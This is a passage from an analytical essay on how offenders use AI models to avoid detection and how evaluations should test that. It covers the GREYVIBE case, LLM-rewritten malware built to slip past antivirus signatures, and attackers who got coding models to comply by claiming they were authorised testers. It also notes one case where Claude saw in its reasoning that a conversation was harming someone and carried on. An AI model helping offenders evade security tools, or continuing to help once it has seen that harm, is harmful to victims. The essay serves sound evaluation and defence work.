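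The same models also help people catch offenders. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. The estimate covers only ChatGPT and doesn't measure how many people avoided losing money, but any calculation of the overall effect would have to count those people.

Offenders who use AI keep giving themselves away, which is another argument that its effects are small. One Chinese-language group in the same report had ChatGPT adjust the tone and regional wording of its phishing emails, then left implausible contact details in the signatures. At least one email address that reportedly sent phishing messages had also been used to register a ChatGPT account. VoidLink's developer left his server open. The most detailed example is a group called GREYVIBE.

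### GREYVIBE

The Finnish security company WithSecure (2026) announced on 28 May that it had discovered GREYVIBE, a group that had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. The group used phishing emails and fake websites for an adult club. *GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026), the company's full account, reports strong evidence that the group used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an image generator. It apparently used them for almost everything, from the fake websites to the malware and the commands it ran on victims' computers.

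GREYVIBE is at most partly a criminal case. Hassan Nejad has high confidence that its activities serve Russian state interests, mainly by gathering intelligence about Ukraine. He has moderate confidence that the group has ties to cybercrime, and low-to-moderate confidence that it includes current or former criminals, partly because a basic version of its malware also appeared in seemingly unrelated criminal campaigns. The group also installed a cryptocurrency miner on a few victims' machines, which suggests a profit motive but could have been meant to mislead.

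This matters when we use GREYVIBE as evidence about criminals. People who work for the Russian state, or with its approval, have little reason to fear arrest for attacking Ukraine, so they may take fewer precautions than a fraudster whose own police are looking for him.

The group probably used AI to avoid detection. In March 2026 it began using a rewritten version of its main malware, PhantomRelay, and Hassan Nejad has high confidence that a language model did the rewriting. The main functions stayed the same, and he thinks the largely cosmetic changes were probably meant to get past existing detection signatures. He doesn't report how many antivirus products the new version evaded, or for how long.

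The group may also have used AI to hide its past. Investigators often connect a new campaign to an old one because the attackers have reused malware or distinctive code. Hassan Nejad found few such links for GREYVIBE and suggests that the group may have deliberately used language models to replace its old tools. If so, this would help the group more than getting one file past a scanner. But there would also be few links if the group were new.

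WithSecure's press release describes PhantomRelay and the group's other main malware as "all assessed to have been developed with LLM assistance", but in the full report, Hassan Nejad has only low confidence that a model helped to write the original PhantomRelay.

Whatever help the group got, it made a lot of mistakes:

- From June 2025 it uploaded hundreds of test samples to VirusTotal, where researchers could follow its development work.
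- A developer left a username and details of his computer in files that the group later used in attacks.
- The group used the same unusual icon in two campaigns, although it didn't suit the disguise in one of them, and this helped WithSecure connect the two.
- Its computers and several of its servers were set to Moscow time.
- Design flaws in another of its malware programs, LegionRelay, let WithSecure watch its activity for months.

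Only the last of these mistakes has much to do with AI. Hassan Nejad has moderate-to-high confidence that the group used a language model to help build LegionRelay, although a human programmer could have made the same mistake. The others are ordinary carelessness, which a chatbot can't prevent unless someone asks it to check.

Without a language model, the group might have used ready-made malware. Antivirus products would have recognised much of it more easily, but it might not have left the group's activity exposed for months. AI could therefore have helped GREYVIBE evade antivirus software while making the group easier for researchers to watch.

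Researchers had exposed a great deal about the group, but it was still operating in April 2026, at least eight months after its attacks began, and WithSecure hadn't definitively linked it to any known group. The case is good evidence that AI doesn't protect a careless group from exposure, but much weaker evidence of how a careful group would have done with the same tools.

Hassan Nejad found significant similarities between GREYVIBE's phishing campaigns and the operation in which Google had found CANFAIL, the malware padded with irrelevant AI-written code. If the same group was behind both, the two cases aren't independent examples of careless AI use.

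### The cases nobody sees

All the offenders in these reports came to somebody's attention. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the study can't include anyone who got past both. Companies sometimes need outside help to find offenders. Calcalist reports that OpenAI identified the accounts of SweetSpecter, a group probably based in China, after a warning from a reliable source.

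Some invented figures show how much this could distort the record. Suppose 900 careless offenders and 100 careful ones use a hosted chatbot, which runs on a company's servers. The company catches 20 percent of the careless users and 2 percent of the careful ones, and publishes every case. Another 500 offenders run models on their own computers, where the company can't see them.

| Group | Offenders | Cases | Share of all offenders | Share of cases |
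|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless users of the hosted chatbot | 900 | 180 | 60% | 99% |
| Careful users of the hosted chatbot | 100 | 2 | 7% | 1% |
| Users of local models | 500 | 0 | 33% | 0% |

Careful people make up 10 percent of the chatbot's users but only 2 of its 182 cases, or about 1 percent. Anyone who read all 182 cases would conclude that offenders who use AI are careless. If the chatbot had greatly helped half of the careful users to hide, the reader could expect to find only one of them in the cases. Even if the company caught 10 percent of the careful users instead of 2 percent, they would make up only 10 of 190 cases.

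These figures don't show that the model helped anyone, since the careful users may have been just as careful before they tried a chatbot. But the company's cases would look much the same whether or not the model had helped those users, so a long list of careless offenders is weak evidence about whether it did.

The real percentages could be very different, and a company can't calculate its own because it doesn't know how many offenders it has missed. The figure of 500 local users may be far too high, since forum users in the Cambridge study complained about local models.

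A few researchers have found evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company noticing the misuse. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco's Talos research group collected from attackers' own computers, where coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left them. The attackers mostly got models to comply simply by claiming they had permission for what they were doing.

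This seems to conflict with Flossman's statement that OpenAI's safeguards had "worked as intended" when requests became clearly malicious. Both accounts could be accurate, because claiming to be an authorised tester makes a request less clearly malicious. Talos also examined several companies' products and published ten months later. Still, Biasini's evidence makes me less confident that a refusal stops an attacker. One attacker in the logs gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. A company that saw only the first conversation would have counted it as a success for its safeguards.

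Biasini also found that skilled attackers got far more out of AI than novices did. In the tests in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a user's apparent sophistication made little difference to the models' answers. These findings are compatible if experts and beginners get similar help but experts make better use of it. In that case, the published record could underrepresent the offenders who benefit most, because skilled people are probably also better at staying out of it. Talos's logs don't fully solve this problem, since they come from people who left them where a security company could collect them.

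The tools have also changed quickly since Flossman spoke. Anthropic's September 2026 report concluded that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. None of this establishes that offenders have become harder to catch, and breaking into systems and hiding are different skills. But the espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it gained more than a small improvement in efficiency.

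### How good is the evidence for each kind of help?

I think Flossman's assessment is probably right about most of the people OpenAI had caught by October 2025. It is much less reliable for careful offenders, people using local models, and anything agents have made possible since then.

The evidence also varies between the four kinds of help, and much of it shows only that people used the models, not whether doing so made them harder to catch. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a political influence operation, not a criminal one, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. Such code could automate accounts without making them harder for the platforms to detect.

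In the table, "strong" evidence of use means several well-documented cases from more than one source. Evidence of effect means some sign that offenders stayed hidden longer than they would have without a model.

| Kind of help | Evidence of use | Evidence of effect | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding identity and location | Strong: remote workers and scam networks used chatbots to build and maintain false identities | Weak: some of the deceptions worked, but similar ones worked before chatbots | Capable impostors who need little help and ask few questions |
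| Getting code past security software | Strong: AI companies and security firms have seen many attempts | Weak: some AI-written code passed scans, but nobody compared it with similar human-written code | Skilled programmers who remove signs of AI or use local models |
| Disguising automated or fraudulent activity | Strong: forum users vary their posts with AI, and one studio ran thousands of AI dating profiles | Weak: no figures on whether these accounts last longer than others | Accounts that platforms never notice, and platforms' unpublished records of those they remove |
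| Hiding evidence and proceeds | Weak: a few court cases, some with unproven allegations, and scattered forum posts | None: in the court cases, the questions became evidence for the prosecution | People whom police never suspect, and payments that AI companies can't see |

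## What should evaluations test, given this record?

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or of what it will help someone else do. AI companies run evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. Evaluations could fill some of the gaps in the record of criminal cases, because a tester can give the same task to people with and without a model and count the failures as well as the successes. So far, testers have mostly measured whether a model can break into a system, and much less often whether anyone would notice the break-in.

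Companies also test whether a model could hide its own behaviour from its developer, but those tests don't measure whether it helps an offender to hide.

### Current tests of evasion

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's tests on what attackers had tried to do with AI. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI. These include phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. The researchers compare their selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, since both need updating as habits change.

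Most of the 12,000 attempts seem to have come from organised hacking groups, often working for governments, that used Google's Gemini. A romance scammer or an embezzler would have asked for different things, so these attempts are a poor guide to how ordinary criminals avoid detection.

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to attack a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. An outside company supplied 50 challenges that had never been public, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. It succeeded on 40 percent of the operational-security challenges, which covered avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting. It succeeded on 30 percent of the challenges in writing malware, 11 percent of those in gathering information about a target, and 6 percent of those in exploiting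 software flaws.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The numbers are small. If no challenge belonged to two groups, the published figures fit successes in 6 of 15 operational security challenges and 1 of 16 exploitation challenges.

They concluded that existing evaluations often overlook evasion, although AI has considerable potential to help with it. The claim about AI's potential is less certain, partly because of their own survey of the resources attacks require. Ten security experts at Google estimated what a typical colleague would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The researchers called a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it needed at least 10 percent of the total resources. Preparing the malware or other tools was a bottleneck in nine of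 the attacks, installing them in two, and controlling them remotely in three.

Installation and remote control are also the stages where the researchers thought evasion skills mattered most. The model was therefore relatively good at evasion, which the experts considered fairly cheap, and this limits how much an attacker could save. But some of the cost of evasion probably falls in the preparation stage, when the attacker makes malware that security software won't recognise. The cost of an attack also doesn't include the consequences of getting caught.

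The newest figures on evasion are from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. One of the three sets of tests has 22 short challenges in three groups, and the table gives the average success rates.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
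| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two groups, so the two it didn't solve must have been about evasion. In the 2025 tests, Gemini did best at operational security and worst at exploitation. The two sets of challenges aren't comparable, but models have clearly become much better at breaking in, while the latest one is hardly better than its predecessor at going unnoticed.

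That is mildly reassuring, although a 52 percent success rate is still useful to an attacker who can tolerate failures. After a failure in a test, the model simply tries again, but in a real attack the first failure may alert the defenders.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses larger simulations called cyber ranges, which imitate an organisation's whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so an easily detected attack could score as well as a stealthy one. AISI acknowledges that it can't say whether Mythos could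 attack a well-defended system, and plans to build ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

In another experiment, AISI looked for weaknesses to fix in one of its own systems by running several leading models against a test copy with the same detection systems and defences as the live version. Every model found some. A similar setup would suit tests of evasion, because the model would face defences that an organisation relies on.

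*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a way to add defenders without hiring people. One AI agent attacks a network while others monitor and protect it, and the results are compared with those for the same network without defenders. On undefended networks, the attackers' success rates ranged from 41 to 100 percent. To measure evasion, a tester could also record when the defending agents first noticed something. But the result depends on how good those agents are. If attackers and defenders both improve with each new model, their scores against each other may stay the same while the danger to a company with older defences grows.

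Companies report their own tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it to carry out a fraud as an agent. The card's overview doesn't separate help with committing a fraud from help with hiding it. Astra could have improved by refusing to write scam messages while still inventing fake senders for them as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

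### A formula for setting priorities

Testers can't test everything, and they would choose badly if they simply counted published cases, because some kinds of misuse are much easier to see than others. A simple formula allows for this:

$$\text{priority} = \text{estimated use} \times \text{marginal help} \times \text{harm}$$

$$\text{estimated use} = \frac{\text{observed cases}}{\text{chance of being observed}}$$

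Suppose investigators know of 100 cases of one kind of help, and half of all such cases come to light. The real number is then about 200. If they know of only 10 cases of another kind, but just 2 percent of such cases come to light, the real number is about 500. The second kind is then more than twice as common as the first, even though investigators know of only a tenth as many cases.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 2 percent. At 5 percent, 10 cases would imply 200, and the two kinds would be equally common. At 10 percent, they would imply 100, and the original order would return. Nobody knows the true percentage for any kind of concealment, so a tester should try a range of values and check whether the order changes.

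The formula doesn't work when investigators have seen no cases, because zero divided by any percentage is zero, and there may still be hidden cases. By a standard statistical rule, a count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to about three. If only 1 percent of cases are detected, there could be as many as 300 that nobody has seen.

Marginal help and harm can change the order again. Marginal help could be the increase in an offender's chance of staying hidden compared with using existing tools, and harm could be the extra damage he does if he isn't caught. If that damage is €10,000 per offender for both kinds of help, raising the chance of staying hidden by 5 percentage points for the 200 users would add €100,000 in expected damage. Raising it by only 1 point for the 500 users would add €50,000, so the first kind of help should get priority.

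Testers need to know the marginal help before they choose a test, but that is what the test is supposed to measure. They can start with a plausible range. A kind of help that might add nothing or a great deal is a better candidate for a quick, cheap test than one whose effect everybody agrees is modest. The result narrows the range and may justify a more expensive test.

### Applying it to the four kinds of help

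The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the cases and blind spots described in earlier sections. Someone who gives more weight to unseen cases could reasonably choose different ratings.

| Kind of help | Estimated use | Marginal help | Harm per case | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding identity and location | High | Moderate, and greatest for people who write poor English | Often high | High |
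| Getting code past security software | High | Small for beginners, perhaps large for skilled people with agents | High | High for agents, medium for single requests |
| Disguising automated or fraudulent activity | High | Moderate | Usually low, but spread over many accounts | Medium |
| Hiding evidence and proceeds | Unknown | Unknown | Anything from trivial to very severe | A cheap test first |

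False identities rate high for use and often high for harm, but only moderate for marginal help. Remote workers and scam centres have used chatbots for months at a time, and victims can lose their savings. The marginal help is uncertain because the same frauds worked before chatbots, but it probably isn't zero, since a scammer who doesn't speak his victim's language needs a translator or a model, and the model is cheaper.

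Companies already have many observed cases of malware and some tests for it, so another test of whether a model will disguise a single file would add little. It would be more useful to test the method of the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it, because criminals could copy that method.

The best evidence of adoption on the forums is for making bots look human. Each fake account usually does little damage, but the same accounts can support investment fraud or harassment, so a tester who counts only the damage from spam posts would underestimate the harm.

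Hiding evidence and proceeds is the hardest use to rank as a testing priority. Investigators have seen few cases, and an AI company can easily mistake a launderer's question about invoices for ordinary bookkeeping. The model's answers could be worthless, or they could save a launderer from paying a corrupt accountant. As a simple first test, testers could ask experienced financial investigators to read a model's advice and advice from ordinary web searches, without knowing which was which, and judge whether either would have delayed them.

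### Comparing models with existing tools

The group without a model should have everything else an offender could use, including a search engine, forum guides, free software and some money to spend on criminal services.

Security professionals regularly attack their clients' systems with permission. Some of them could attack a practice network with a model's help and others without it, while a separate team tries to catch them. The testers would measure evasion by recording how long each attacker went unnoticed. To measure concealment, which published hacking tests mostly leave out, another team could then study the traces and try to work out which attacks came from the same person.

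Such a trial would need many participants to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose the defenders catch 50 percent of the attackers who use existing tools. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent, at the usual level of statistical significance, the trial would need nearly 400 attackers in each group, compared with about 40 to detect a fall to 20 percent. Testers could run AI agents instead, thousands of times more cheaply, but this would measure the agents' ability without a person, who might correct their mistakes or make new ones.

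Trials should include skilled participants as well as beginners. Hughes and colleagues found that coding assistants mainly made capable people more productive, whereas companies have often worried about models that turn novices into experts. A trial limited to students could miss that effect. So could a trial that measured only whether participants succeeded, since an expert might succeed without the model but take a week instead of a day.

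### Testing harmless-looking requests

Many offenders in the published cases never asked for anything obviously criminal. The Russian-speaking malware writer whom OpenAI banned asked for components and apparently assembled them elsewhere. If a tester checks only whether a model refuses one blunt request, the model can pass and still help a user like this with the whole project.

OpenAI tested Astra with some conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals that the user may intend harm, but the conversation as a whole does. Testers could adapt this method to concealment by writing sets of requests that make sense separately but add up to a false identity, a disguised program or a false paper trail, then scoring the complete set.

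Some offenders also split their requests across accounts, as the developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case did. The link between those requests can't be detected from one conversation, so refusal is the wrong thing to measure. Testers would have to check whether the provider's monitoring links the accounts. Most results in the Astra card come from testing the model without the provider's wider safeguards. That makes sense for finding weaknesses in the model, but it doesn't show how much help an offender would get from the finished product.

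The test should also include innocent users who make the same requests as offenders. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 people who make a given request are offenders, and that a monitoring system flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 offenders and 999 innocent people, so only about 8 percent of the flagged users would be offenders. A company that banned everyone flagged would lose many honest customers, and one that reported them all would overwhelm the police.

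### Long deceptions and fake accounts

Testers can't tell from a short conversation whether a model would keep a false identity going. Suppose an employer or a romance victim has a 2 percent chance each day of noticing a contradiction. About 16 percent of false identities would go undetected for 90 days. If a model halves the daily risk to 1 percent, about 40 percent would. A tester who watched for an afternoon would see almost no difference between the two risks.

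A better test would last for weeks and change who is typing, as scam centres do between shifts. Volunteers who knew that some of their contacts were impostors could report when they became suspicious and why. Half the impostors would use a language model, and the others would use a translation program and a shared page of notes. The model might help impostors keep their stories more consistent but make them sound less human, and they could then be caught sooner.

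Testers should also check whether the model recognises when it is helping to harm someone, and whether it then stops. In Anthropic's dating-app case, Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a conversation was harming someone and then carried on. Even after weeks of conversation, a refusal would still protect the victim from further harm.

For automated accounts, evaluations should measure whether model-written posts help the accounts last longer. A platform judges an account by its device, connection and timing as well as its words, which is why forum users buy phone farms. A tester would keep those other features the same and change only the text, giving one group of accounts model-written posts and the other posts from older software that swaps words in a template. Outsiders can't do this properly without the platform's help, since they would be breaking its rules and couldn't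 tell why it had removed an account.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its safeguards, so testing whether the original version refuses is of little use. Testers should instead measure how much help the model gives once someone has altered it to refuse nothing.

Evaluations should also compare a new downloadable model with the uncensored models already available. The new model adds to the problem only if it is better at helping criminals avoid detection, or does the same work on a cheaper computer. If it does neither, withholding it would inconvenience researchers without stopping criminals. If it is much better, the developer needs to know before the release, because it can't take the model back afterwards.

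For a hosted model, the developer should run the test with and without the safeguards. The difference shows how much the safeguards reduce the help an offender gets. The run without safeguards also shows how much help an offender would get if he found a reliable jailbreak.

### Should observed use decide what gets tested?

Testers have strong practical reasons to give more weight to uses that investigators have seen. Doing so keeps them from spending months on an attack that no criminal would bother with, such as Rowhammer, which researchers have demonstrated but criminals have ignored. Testers who invent a criminal are also likely to make him too much like themselves, whereas real cases show how offenders phrase their requests, which tools they combine with a model and where they get stuck.

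Hughes and colleagues support this approach. They accept that regulators and developers should try to anticipate harms, but argue that hype about AI has made this difficult. They also warn against assuming that criminals will adopt AI the way software companies have, since most cybercrime doesn't depend on technical skill.

The main objection is that observed use lags behind what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of that trend. So when police publish a case a year after the offence, the models involved are much weaker than those then on sale.

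This argument is weaker for evasion than for hacking in general. AISI measured a narrow set of cyber tasks, and Irregular found almost no change in evasion between two models that differed greatly in other skills. If evasion improves more slowly, old cases stay relevant for longer. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and a new way of organising agents could improve evasion without a better underlying model.

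Rare, severe cases are also hard to assess. A single launderer who hides money for many violent groups could do more harm than a thousand people with fake social media accounts. The formula accounts for this by including harm, but its estimate of use would be based on one case or none.

Observed use can also be low because safeguards work. If a company stopped testing whether its model refuses to help launder money because it had seen so few cases, it might not notice when a later model began to help. Companies also find more of what they look for. A company that monitors closely for malware will observe many malware cases, conclude that malware is the priority, and monitor for it even more closely. Dividing observed use by the chance of observing it should correct for this, but only if someone estimates that chance honestly.

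A sensible compromise would be to spend most of a testing budget according to estimated use and keep the rest for things nobody has yet seen an offender do. The selection criteria of Rodriguez and colleagues are consistent with this, because they include severity and the likely benefit from AI as well as frequency. Evaluators should also run new tests when a model's general ability jumps, without waiting for cases to appear.

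Two other signs might give earlier warning than criminal cases do. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets to appear if legitimate companies can automate whole processes with agents, so testers could track what those companies automate and test models on the criminal equivalents. They also suggest that the prices of illicit AI image services could indicate how well safeguards work, since people pay for these services only when they can't easily make the images themselves. Prices for jailbroken coding help might be informative in the same way, though prices also fall when sellers compete or buyers lose interest.

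### How urgent are tests of agents?

Europol and the Cambridge researchers seem to disagree about AI agents. In its 2026 assessment, Europol warns that criminals' use of agents to automate parts of online fraud will raise the threat to "unprecedented levels", and it expects an "autonomous digital workforce" to replace much of the human labour. The Cambridge researchers, Hughes and colleagues, summarise their main recommendation to industry, policymakers and police as "don't panic".

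The Europol report and the study by Hughes and colleagues partly cover different things. Europol's report is meant to help officials plan, and it introduces its closing chapter as examples of what the future might look like. Hughes and colleagues describe what people on open forums had done by July 2026. For the period before 2026, they found almost no discussion of agents for running the routine side of cybercrime, and no market for agents that would set up servers or cash out stolen money. In 2026, the agents that forum users discussed mostly handled dull administrative work and the behaviour of bots.

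The forum evidence is a good reason not to base tests on Europol's most dramatic wording. Europol doesn't say when the unprecedented threat will arrive or how to measure it, so it would be hard to tell whether the prediction had failed. It also published little evidence of agents being used in actual fraud cases.

But the Cambridge advice isn't a reason to postpone tests of agents either. Since July 2026, Anthropic has described both the espionage group with the self-repairing malware and extortionists whose agents did nearly all the work of breaking into dozens of companies' systems. The forum data are most likely to miss skilled groups like these. Hughes and colleagues also want AI companies to keep strengthening their safeguards, which they credit with making large-scale crime more expensive. Companies can't strengthen those safeguards well without testing them.

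The most urgent test of agents would therefore compare an agent with a skilled person using existing tools. Each would try to keep a harmless stand-in for malware running on a practice network while defenders updated their detection methods. If the agent kept it running no longer than the person did, and cost as much, ordinary criminals would probably not switch. If the agent kept it running far longer for a few euros a day, companies would have good reason to restrict that ability before police reported criminals using it.
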